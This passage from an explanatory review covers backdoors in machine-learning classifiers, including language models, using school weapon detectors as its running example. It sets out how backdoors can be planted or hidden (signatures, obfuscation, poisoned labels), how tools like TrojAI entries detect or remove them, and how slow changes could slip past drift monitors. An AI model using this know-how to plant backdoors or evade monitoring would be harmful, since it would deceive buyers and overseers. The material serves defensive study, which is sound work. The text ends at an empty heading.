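Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to many more models by assuming that the firm scrambles its software before selling it. Firms have honest reasons to do this, such as protecting their designs or private training data. The technique, called indistinguishability obfuscation, makes a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

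A trainer can provably hide a backdoor in any neural network by obfuscating it. Even with the full weights, a customer can't distinguish the result from a network without a backdoor that was obfuscated the same way, and seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't reveal how to make new ones. The method turns the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, scrambles the circuit, and turns the result back into a network.

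Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Their theorem also wouldn't apply if a customer refused to buy obfuscated models. A readable model could still contain hidden changes, but an unreadable one would at least be a reason to ask questions.

### Why poisoned labels give less protection

An attacker who can only supply labels for the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker can't plant a rule that is easy for her to install but too hard for a defender to work out.

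The argument is short. Let V be the hidden rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs labelled according to V, and the training procedure turns S into a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. Now suppose that a defender has her own sample of the same size, drawn and labelled in the same way. She can run the same training procedure and watch when the resulting model misbehaves:

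h(x) = 1 if the model trained on her sample misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

The defender's h reconstructs V, the attacker's trigger rule. If the attacker's method typically misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, h will have about the same error rates. Poisoned labels install a rule by making the model learn it from examples, so they can't install a rule that is too hard to learn that way, such as a signature check.

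A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the model's input during use, the defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the program multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024, and counted the list as a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

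| With 10,000 triggers | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard rule | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The attacker's models got 82–87% of their training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the test shows only that ordinary training failed, and another efficient method might still work. With three backdoors from earlier research on text, the attacker's accuracy was 79–90% and the defender's was 80–88%.

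#### What the defender needs

The theorem assumes that the defender has the model's weights, knows the training procedure, and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggers. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A school that has had one strange gun alert may have only one trigger picture, without knowing that it is a trigger. By the time the school had collected hundreds, the backdoor would already have caused a lot of harm.

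In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples without knowing the rule by using an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The rule required a certain number of phrases to appear together. For one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it needed more examples, and for ten it mostly failed, even with 10,000 examples.

Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a rule from examples that somebody has already sorted into triggers and non-triggers, so it gives no method for deciding whether a newly bought model has a backdoor.

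The proof doesn't directly cover attackers who leave the labels correct and design the training pictures around a secret. The hair dryer attack by Cheng and colleagues used altered pictures with correct labels. Their mark was simple, so a defender with enough marked pictures could presumably learn to recognize it, but proving that would take a separate argument.

### Labels, random numbers and weights

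Kaneko's theorem may seem to contradict the earlier ones, but they give the attacker control of different things.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Labels of the training data | Weights and labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the rule |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | The finished model | Answers to queries | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
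| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random features | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient test finds the backdoor in two simple kinds of network |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The finished model, before obfuscation | Obfuscated weights | No efficient test finds the backdoor |

A trainer with access to the weights can write a signature check into the model, so the model doesn't have to learn it from examples. In the random-features attack, the trainer leaves the data and labels unaltered and inserts the secret through the random numbers. Someone who only labels pictures can't use either method.

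In a weapon detection system, a contractor who labels footage would be in the position Kaneko describes. So would an outsider who gets mislabelled pictures into the training data, as long as she doesn't also tailor them to a secret. The firm that trains the detector has all the powers in the table.

### Checking one suspicious input

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a normal classifier and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker changes the classifier's answer for that input while changing its answers for at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the normal classifier with a random input or the altered one with the trigger,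 and must say which pair it received.

One defence is to train a fresh classifier on examples labelled by the suspect model, then compare the two models' answers on the suspicious input. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no affected inputs (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), so the fresh classifier will almost certainly not learn the backdoor. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the normal behaviour, the fresh classifier will probably give the answer the suspect model would have given without the backdoor, and the disagreement reveals the trigger. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

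However, the normal behaviour has to be simple enough to learn from a sample that small. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a type of classifier can label in every possible combination. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by this number. Modern image classifiers are very flexible, so this defence guarantees little for them. Training several new detectors after each gun alert would also be slow and expensive.

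Defence can take much less computation for decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes/no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular answer that takes 20 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore tends to involve a long series of questions, which the defender can count. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.1% of normal inputs would need 20 questions or more (1,000 / 2²⁰), so there would be few false warnings.

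No such defence works for every program if obfuscation is possible. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a program that uses a secret key to calculate a random-looking yes or no for every input. The attacker modifies the key so that it can no longer produce the answer for the trigger, stores the opposite answer separately, and obfuscates the result. The obfuscation hides that one answer is stored separately, and the stored answer looks as random as any other, so the defender can't detect the change even when she has the trigger. This program is artificial, though, and the proof doesn't show that an attacker could hide a change to a useful gun detector in the same way.

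The defences also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A trainer with a grudge might meet this condition if her method would work equally well against any member of the public, but she would not meet it if she could design the whole model around a victim she had already chosen.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can choose the victim. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that selects returns for human auditors to check, but the firm that trained it has included a secret blacklist of people who will be audited even if their returns are honest. This closely resembles a surveillance system that flags a chosen person, because the victim's data doesn't need to change.

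Their solution removes backdoors without having to detect them, much as washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see. An older idea, which the 2022 paper also analyses, is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. That helps if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a trainer who wants to blacklist someone can corrupt the answers for every input close to the victim's, so all the noisy copies produce the same wrong answer.

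The new method runs the model on inputs that are mostly far from the victim's. Suppose the correct score depends on a single number t and follows the straight line 1 + 0.5t. The victim has t = 2 and should score 2, but the trainer has made the model give 9 to everyone near that point. The model's scores at t = 6 and t = 8 are 4 and 5, and extending the line through them back to t = 2 gives 2, the correct score. The trainer may have corrupted a few other points too, so the method repeats this with many random pairs and takes the median.

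Small errors grow when the line is extended. If the model gave 4.1 and 4.9 instead of 4 and 5, the estimate for the victim would be 2.5, which is off by 0.5, five times the error in each of the model's values. In the basic version of the method, the error can grow roughly in proportion to the number of values in the input. For a picture with 150,528 brightness values, the theorem guarantees a final error of at most 1 only if the model's usual error is below about 0.0000003. An improved version could still multiply errors by about 46,000 for such a picture, ignoring constant factors, and it also assumes that any noise in the correct labels is random.

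Neither version would work on a weapon detector, because whether a picture shows a gun isn't a straight-line function of its pixels. A related method for polynomials has similar limits. Another method handles yes/no inputs whose correct labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a decision tree with few levels. It uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then recalculates their importance from fresh, honestly labelled data. Software that rates drivers on a handful of yes/no facts might roughly fit this case, but the theorem also assumes that all combinations of facts are equally common.

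The customer can check the model's average accuracy with a small random sample, but she generally has to assume that the correct labels have the simple form the proof requires. Even then, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that the cleaned answers are essentially what an honest source would have given, and a model from an honest source can still be wrong about an innocent person.

### Do the new attacks on lattices matter?

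On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, including a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. The algorithm doesn't appear to expose the hidden backdoors in one of the 2022 proofs, but another attack could in principle, because that proof assumes lattice problems are hard to solve.

The algorithm works on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make encryption more efficient. The 2022 proof relies on arbitrary lattices without such structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on these, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance. CIRG considers other parts of the work meaningful evidence that systems using unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers. Anthropic also said its confidence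 in unstructured lattices had risen while its long-term confidence in structured ones had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

Even for structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it becomes faster than older methods only when the structure is extremely large. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It also mentions separate attacks that use ordinary computers, but these also target structured lattices.

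The signature backdoor is safer still, because the trainer can use any secure signature scheme, including one not based on lattices. The results on obfuscation would need rechecking only if a particular obfuscator used structured lattices. Kaneko's central argument doesn't depend on any problem being computationally hard, since the defender repeats what the attacker did.

### Buying a finished model

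A police force or school district that buys a finished model can't prove through testing that the model has no backdoor. The weights are worth asking for because having them rules out some ways of hiding a backdoor and makes more defences possible, but they aren't enough to prove that there isn't one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it might contain a backdoor.

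The buyer can get stronger evidence from the training process. Cryptographic methods allow a firm to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were random, because the random-features attack changes only those numbers. Such proofs require much more computing than the training itself. They also work best when the firm supplies only computing power, but most public bodies are buying expertise as well. A different firm could choose the data and the training program, but the buyer would then have to trust that firm.

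The buyer should also keep the exact inputs that triggered its alerts. Without them, no one can check a suspicious input or reconstruct a rule, and a compressed copy may have lost the last digits, which contained a signature.

A backdoor that nobody can find in the model still has visible effects. Reviewers can catch a false gun alert by looking at the picture, but they have no such check on a "suspicious" travel history. There, the police would depend much more on the honesty of whoever trained the software.

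## Tests of tools that search a model for hidden behaviour

Cryptography can hide a backdoor from every practical test, but the backdoors that researchers usually plant are much simpler, and a good tool may find them. In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme called TrojAI to develop and test such tools. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results.

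### How TrojAI tested the tools

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with a backdoor. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. In each round, the testers published some labelled models for practice and withheld others. Research teams submitted detection tools as software packages, and NIST ran these on the withheld models on its own machines, without internet access. Each tool had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor. It had access to the model's weights but not its training data, which is much the same access a police force has when it buys a finished product.

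In the image rounds, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a colour filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. A trigger could make an object detector miss an object, detect one that wasn't there, move an object's box or change its label.

The main score was the AUROC, here the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher probability than a clean one (50% for guessing).

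### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis starts from a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. The tool summarizes the weights in each layer by their minimum, maximum, average, spread and some measures of their structure. It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these summaries, and applies it to the suspect model without needing to run that model on any images.

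A backdoor can leave a trace because the model must give one label to any picture that contains the trigger, whatever else is in it. A team at the University of California San Diego found that this tends to produce unusually large positive weights for that label in the last layer. Their tool adds up the weights for each label and checks whether one total stands out:

Q = (highest total − second highest) / (highest total − lowest)

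Suppose, with invented numbers, that the totals for five labels are 4.0, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5 and 7.0. Then Q = 2.5 / 3.0 ≈ 0.83. If the last total were 4.7, Q would be 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29. The trace should be fainter if the trigger works on only one kind of object, because the favoured label then has to cover fewer pictures.

Weight analysis is usually fast. One team's tool assessed a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, although it needed 34 hours for a round of object detectors, where it calculated many more measures. Assembling the reference models takes more resources. Early rounds provided about 1,000 practice models, but some later ones provided only one clean and one backdoored model. A school district that buys one weapon detector has no such collection of reference models.

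The buyer has an advantage if the vendor adapted a public model, because the tool can subtract the public model's weights and examine only what changed. Without a common starting point, the weights of two models may not line up, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. One tool dealt with this by sorting the weights by size. Sorting raised its AUROC from 44% to 90% on traffic sign classifiers trained from scratch. On one type of classifier adapted from a public model, sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80%, presumably because the weights already lined up and sorting discarded their positions.

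Large models are harder to check this way because a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes spread over millions of weights, none of which looks unusual.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for the smallest change to a picture that forces the model to give a particular answer. The tool picks a label, such as "gun", and puts a random patch on a few clean pictures. It calculates how changing each pixel in the patch would affect the score for "gun", adjusts the patch accordingly, and repeats this many times. In simplified form, it minimizes

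average error in producing the chosen label + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how strongly the tool prefers small patches. It then does the same for the other labels. In a clean model, most labels should need a fairly large patch. If nine labels need about 1,000 pixels each and the tenth needs only 40, the tenth probably has a backdoor.

This method can work without reference models, although some TrojAI teams used them to judge the patches they found. It also produces a candidate trigger that a person can inspect and test, while weight analysis produces only a probability. Its drawback is computing time. One tool, K-Arm, works on all the labels in turn and gives more time to those whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier tools.

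Object detectors take longer to search because the tool must also consider which object the trigger affects and where the patch goes. Existing tools needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the testers allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed ODSCAN, which first picks the most likely pairs of true and false labels. It tries to change every box in the picture for a few steps, then concentrates on the boxes where the false label's score is rising most. It finished in a few hundred seconds per model. On 594 object detectors, it was right 94% of the time on average, compared with 61% for tools adapted from those used on image classifiers.

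ODSCAN searches only for polygon-shaped patches. This suits TrojAI, whose triggers were polygons, but the tool might do worse against an ordinary object such as the mug that Liu and colleagues used as a trigger.

### Scores by type of model

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in five rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
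| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 72% | 71% |

In four earlier rounds with image classifiers, trigger inversion reached 91–93%.

Weight analysis did much worse in the second object detection round than in the first, while the score of ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, fell only slightly. The first round used two model designs and one set of pictures, so the practice models closely resembled the withheld ones. The second used more designs and several sets of pictures. A buyer whose detector doesn't closely resemble any available reference model should therefore trust trigger inversion more than weight analysis.

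The tools had both their best and some of their worst results on language models. In one round, two teams scored 100%, but the test had only 12 models and their triggers were fixed phrases. A model that had learned the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it when given the first word. The testers then planted triggers that changed the meaning of the answer instead of producing a fixed reply, and every tool scored below 60%. This matters for cameras if operators use vision-language models to describe what is happening. In models that answer questions about pictures, one team improved detection from 60% to 92% for backdoors that need one trigger in the picture and another in the question.

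#### What a score of 93% is worth to a buyer

A tool that caught 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones would have an AUROC of roughly 93%. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, about 85% of that tool's warnings would be right.

Backdoors are probably much rarer among products on sale. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the tool would flag about 157 of every 1,000 models, and only eight or nine of those would have one. About 95% of its warnings would be wrong, for the same reason that most gun alerts are. A clean result would still lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%.

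### Tools that learned the test

A tool can also score well because it has learned the peculiarities of one round. The testers took tools from three early rounds, all with image classifiers, and ran each tool on the models from the other two rounds. One team's tools for the third of these rounds did well on that round's models but poorly on those from both earlier rounds. Another team's tools generalized better to other rounds with each new round, and its last ones also did well on the first round's models and reasonably well on the second's.

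Some tools were also fitted too closely to their practice models. Three early submissions by the second team did very well on the practice models but poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next submission did worse on the practice models but better on the withheld ones. Teams could submit repeatedly, so they might also have tuned their tools to the withheld models. The testers checked for this with a further set of models and found no sign of it.

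Even the better tools did worse on certain models, including some that resemble weapon detectors:

| Round | Harder models | Tools right | Other models | Tools right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 labels | 76% | More labels | 87% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Fewer than 6 labels | 73% | 6 or more labels | 83% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Backdoor changes an object's label | 67% | All others, including clean models | 89% |

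A camera system that looks only for guns and knives has very few labels, and a backdoor that changes labels could make it report an umbrella as a gun. The test results are averages over many tools, so the best tool may have done better, and they are correlations from a small sample. In an earlier round, the testers had analysed around 300 models but estimated that about 900 million combinations of settings were possible.

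### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A tool may find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. Models learn shortcuts from their training pictures, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" when attackers can exploit them like a planted backdoor. A weapon detector might learn one if most of the guns in its training pictures were in gloved hands. Trigger inversion could then produce a small dark patch, resembling a glove, that makes the detector report a gun.

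A positive finding doesn't prove an attack. It may still be a good reason to reject the model, because a student in dark gloves is equally at risk whether the fault is accidental or deliberate. But a police force that wants to accuse its supplier of sabotage would need other evidence, such as the training data or records of who changed them.

False positives were a serious problem throughout TrojAI. The testers had tried to prevent them by making their models as accurate as possible and training the models to resist altered pictures, so that planted triggers would stand out. A commercial model without this training may have more shortcuts that nobody planted, and the same tools would then raise more false warnings about it.

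A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell the two apart. Suppose a face recognition model distinguishes two men only by their noses. Swapping the internal values that represent the nose will swap the names the model gives them. Ex-Ray uses clean pictures from two labels to find the smallest set of values with this effect. It then does the same for pictures with and without the suspicious patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably reproduces a real difference between the labels, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

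This improved the accuracy of three existing tools by 2% to 41%, depending on the tool and the test. It might not work against a careful attacker, because a planted trigger that looked like part of a gun barrel would resemble a real feature that distinguishes "gun" from "no gun".

### Tools for buyers with less information

Many buyers can't see a model's weights because the vendor supplies it as a sealed program or an online service. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a buyer who has one such model and a few clean pictures, and can only submit inputs and read the results.

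Without the weights, the tool can't calculate how each pixel affects the answer, so it uses trial and error. It starts with a random trigger and makes a small random change, such as moving a patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps the change if the trigger works better. Early in the search it also keeps many changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. It keeps fewer of these as the search goes on.

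DeBackdoor rates triggers with a continuous score that rises when a change brings the pictures closer to the false label, even if no label changes. Counting wrong answers would give the search little guidance, because a small improvement to a trigger often changes no labels. The score had a correlation of 0.9998 with the actual success rate.

Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection of backdoors across a range of attacks, models and image datasets. The buyer has to know roughly what kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, filters or distortions, but not their details. The tool would probably miss a backdoor based on digital signatures, because it searches for one trigger that works on many pictures and each signature works on only one.

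*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) checks an object detector's training pictures rather than the finished model. It cuts each picture into slices and runs them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds ordinary slices well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar patch, so the tool flags pictures with large errors as suspicious.

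The researchers, from the Dutch organization TNO, tested this on a small collection of pictures of military and civilian vehicles. They poisoned it with a version of the attack by Chan and colleagues that gives every object in a picture a false label. AutoDetect separated clean from poisoned pictures better than existing methods and used less time and memory. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial share of the pictures, which makes it less practical for someone who can slip in only a few.

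AutoDetect is more useful to the vendor than to a school district, which rarely gets the training pictures. It would not help if someone had changed the weights directly, and it might miss a trigger that looks normal in the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

DeBackdoor relies on attackers usually wanting a trigger to work at least 95% of the time. Someone who wants to get a particular student into trouble can accept a much lower success rate. If a backdoor caused a false gun report in 40% of sightings, and cameras recorded the student ten times in a day, the chance of at least one false report that day would be over 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), assuming the sightings were independent. Requiring several frames in a row to show a gun would reduce this chance.

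A tool could look for weaker triggers, but it would then also find more natural triggers, which are patches that fool a detector with no backdoor. The ODSCAN paper reports that such patches can work more than 50% of the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from backdoored models often work only 50–70% of the time, because the reconstruction is imperfect. These ranges overlap, so ODSCAN also checks how confident the detector is about each falsely labelled box. A backdoor designed to work 40% of the time would be even harder to tell from a natural trigger.

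### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who suspects a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of throwing it away. TrojAI scored repairs by how much they weakened the backdoor and how much ordinary accuracy they preserved:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, it removes 90% of the attack success and keeps 94.7% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947 ≈ 85%. For clean models, fidelity is only the share of accuracy kept.

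This makes the average scores look better than they are. A tool that does nothing gets 0% for every backdoored model and 100% for every clean one, or 50% overall if half the models are clean. In the image classifier round, a method that removes some of the weights scored 52%.

The research institute SRI did much better with a method that compares the model's internal values for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, then corrects suspicious ones. Triggers still worked 7% of the time. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 94% in one place and 97% in another, and the lower figure fits their other numbers. But the method was trained on 144 backdoored models of a similar kind, which a buyer wouldn't have. It also corrects the model's answers while leaving the backdoor in the weights.

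Repairing language models was harder still. The reported averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 43%. The best entry scored 52%, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. Another entry cut that rate to about 40%, but the models' score on a general knowledge test fell to 25%, the same as guessing on a test with four choices per question.

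Another method, SEAM, works without knowledge of the trigger. It retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until the model forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small number of correctly labelled pictures. Its developers report better results than earlier methods on images and text. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

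Repairing every model as a precaution would also risk making them less accurate, and most have no backdoor to remove. In the invented network with a million sightings a day, a weapon detector that lost one percentage point of accuracy could add up to 10,000 false alarms a day to the usual 100.

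## Studies of monitoring in operation

A police force that inspects a model before buying it still needs to notice if the model changes later. The vendor may retrain it on corrupted data, an administrator may lower its threshold, or an intruder may replace the model file. Operators can count alerts, test the model on pictures with known answers, or watch for changes in the incoming pictures.

### Counting false alerts

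In the invented network with 1,000,000 sightings a day, the detector raises about 100 false alerts on a normal day. If the alerts are independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so most days have between 80 and 120.

Suppose a bad retraining raises the false alarm rate for 1% of people from 0.01% to 1%. Their 10,000 daily sightings would then produce 100 false alarms, and everyone else's would produce 99. The table compares this with a backdoor that always flags one marked person, whom the cameras record five times a day.

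| | Normal day | One group affected | One marked person |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 100 | 199 | 105 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Average sightings per false alert | 10,000 | about 5,000 | about 9,500 |
| Increase, in standard deviations | – | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes when the group is affected, but the number of false alerts almost doubles. An operator who investigated every day with more than 130 false alerts would catch this at once, and chance alone would cause such a day less than once a year. The operator can use the total number of alerts without waiting for reviewers to sort them, because real weapons account for fewer than two a day.

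The five extra alerts a day about the marked person are too few to distinguish from the daily variation. Adding up many days helps, because the extra alerts grow in proportion to the number of days, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. After 36 days the excess would be 180 alerts, or three standard deviations. But this person would reach 17 false alerts on the fourth day, and the reviewers in the earlier example had an even chance of approving at least one of 17.

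Such an attack is easier to see in a small system. The students' lawyer in Baltimore County said there were 12 false positives a day there. That number would vary by about 3.5 from day to day, so five extra alerts a day would stand out within about five days.

Counting alerts separately for each camera would also help. With 7,000 cameras and 100 false alerts a day, an average camera raises a false alert every 70 days, so five in a day from one camera would be very unusual, but an innocent fault can cause the same pattern. If the person walks past five different cameras, someone would have to notice that the pictures show the same person.

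Real alerts are not independent either, since a tripod left in a corridor could set off a camera several times. If false alerts always came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double to 20. The group attack would still be obvious, but the marked person would be even harder to find.

### Pictures with known answers

An operator can run the model on the same reference pictures every night and compare the results with earlier ones. If the results differ, the model, its settings or the way the system prepares the pictures has changed.

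The set has to include people from the affected group. If the false alarm rate for that group is 1%, the set needs about 299 pictures of harmless people in the group to have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). The operator usually won't know in advance which group is affected, and a random collection would need about 29,900 pictures to include 299 from a group that makes up 1% of sightings.

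Comparing scores instead of alerts can reveal a change with fewer pictures. If a harmless picture scored 2.0 last night and scores 2.6 tonight, something has changed, even though neither score reaches the threshold of 5. Such a change is a good reason to investigate between updates, but it means little after an update because legitimate retraining changes scores too. Comparing scores also doesn't reveal a lowered threshold, so the operator should record that setting separately.

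A reference set of clean pictures, however large, can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of them. An attacker who sees the set could also train the model to behave well on it, so the operator should keep the set from the vendor.

#### Running two versions side by side

Before switching to an update, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same day's footage, so that daily changes in students and light don't affect the comparison. In the group example, the old version would raise 100 false alerts and the new one 199. Staff could look at every picture the two versions classify differently and might notice that most of the new alerts show similar people.

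This comparison might even find the marked person. If legitimate retraining removed 50 ordinary false alerts and added 50 others, the five pictures of that person would be among only 55 new alerts. But the comparison would miss a backdoor that was already in the old version or whose trigger nobody wore during the trial. It could also miss a harmful change that a vendor spread over many small updates, though comparing the new version with a much older one would help detect it.

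#### Signed files

A vendor can digitally sign the model file, and the operator's computer can check the signature before loading the model. This check detects whether an intruder has swapped or edited the file, unless the intruder also has the vendor's secret key.

The signature shows only who approved the file. If someone corrupts the training data and the vendor signs the retrained model without noticing, the check still passes. The check also doesn't protect the hot list, the video feed or the threshold, unless the vendor signs the settings as well. A model that keeps learning on the operator's machines will soon stop matching its signed file, even if nobody has tampered with it.

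### Watching the inputs

Operators can also compare recent pictures with the training data. If 20% of the training pictures were dark and 50% of this week's are, the model is working in conditions that were less common in its training data. This comparison needs no labels. But it can't detect a change to the model, because a poisoned model and a sound one receive the same pictures. Five sightings of one person also wouldn't noticeably change the statistics of a million sightings.

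Some tools examine each input instead of the average. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied one called CADE, which summarizes each file as a point in a space where similar files lie close together. It measures the file's distance d from the centre of each category and compares this with m, the median distance of that category's training examples. The score for each category is proportional to

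|d − m| / m

If the median distance is 2, a file at distance 3 gets a score of 0.5 and one at distance 8 gets a score of 3. CADE treats a file as unfamiliar if its score is high for every category.

### Watching the errors

Other drift detectors track a model's mistakes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual method for models that learn continuously. The model classifies each new example, receives the right answer and then learns from it. When the error rate rises significantly, the detector signals drift, and the model forgets old data and adjusts to the new. Some detectors also have a lower warning threshold, above which they monitor new examples more closely.

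The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) detects drift from the distance between consecutive errors. In the invented network, the group attack would reduce the average distance between false alerts from 10,000 sightings to about 5,000. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) tested EDDM on classifiers for networks of connected devices. EDDM signalled drift more often than two other detectors did on the same models. For one model, it signalled drift three times in the first 500 test samples, although that model's accuracy was comparatively high and steady.

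A related paper, *Online AutoML* (2026), used EDDM to detect drift while poisoning the data such classifiers learned from. Very few of the drift alarms coincided with poisoning, so the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of an attack. A police force would waste most of its effort if it investigated every alarm as sabotage, but it would miss some real attacks if it ignored them all.

The same paper tested training on altered examples as a defence. At the highest poisoning rate, the best result was an F1-score of 0.904 with flipped labels and 0.933 with added noise. The F1-score combines precision and the detection rate, and 1 is perfect. However, the defence did not consistently help against flipped labels.

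Drift is particularly hard to interpret in security work because attackers cause some of it by changing their methods. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting both the attacks and the normal background. Weapon detection has a milder version of this problem. Students' clothes and bags change every year, and anyone who wants to hide a gun can learn what the cameras miss.

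### Changes too slow to notice

An attacker can try to keep each day's change too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a system produces 100 false alerts a day, and the operator compares each day's count with the average for the previous 30 days. If the attacker raises the daily count by one every four days, it stays only about four above that average, so the check would rarely trigger an alarm. After 400 days, the system would produce 200 false alerts a day.

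Staff would notice the increase much sooner if they compared the daily total with a fixed month when the system was known to work. The daily total would average 130 after 120 days, and a monthly average would show the trend even earlier. But a fixed comparison would also raise alarms when the district installed more cameras or the days grew shorter, so staff would need to update it occasionally, and an attacker could benefit from each update.

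*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests the detection of slow changes in simulated robots' sensor readings. A program learns to predict a robot's next readings, and large prediction errors indicate a fault. After 300 normal steps, the researchers add false drift to the speed readings, at 16 strengths from 0.0001 to 0.5. The drift either grows steadily or swings above and below zero. The swinging drift averages out over time, so an operator who checked only long-term averages would miss it at any strength.

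*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) measured how long a monitoring system took to detect artificial drift in a collection of small images and to recover from it.

| Type of change | Time steps to detection | Time steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 | 58 |
| Gradual, fast | 16 | 63 |
| Gradual, slow | 19 | 72 |
| Recurring, short period | 14 | 61 |
| Recurring, long period | 15 | 60 |

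The slow change took only four more steps to detect but 14 more to recover from. According to the paper, the main difficulty with gradual drift is deciding when to check and correct the model, rather than detecting the change. This may be true of ordinary drift, but an attacker who knew the alarm level could try to avoid detection by making the change much slower.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

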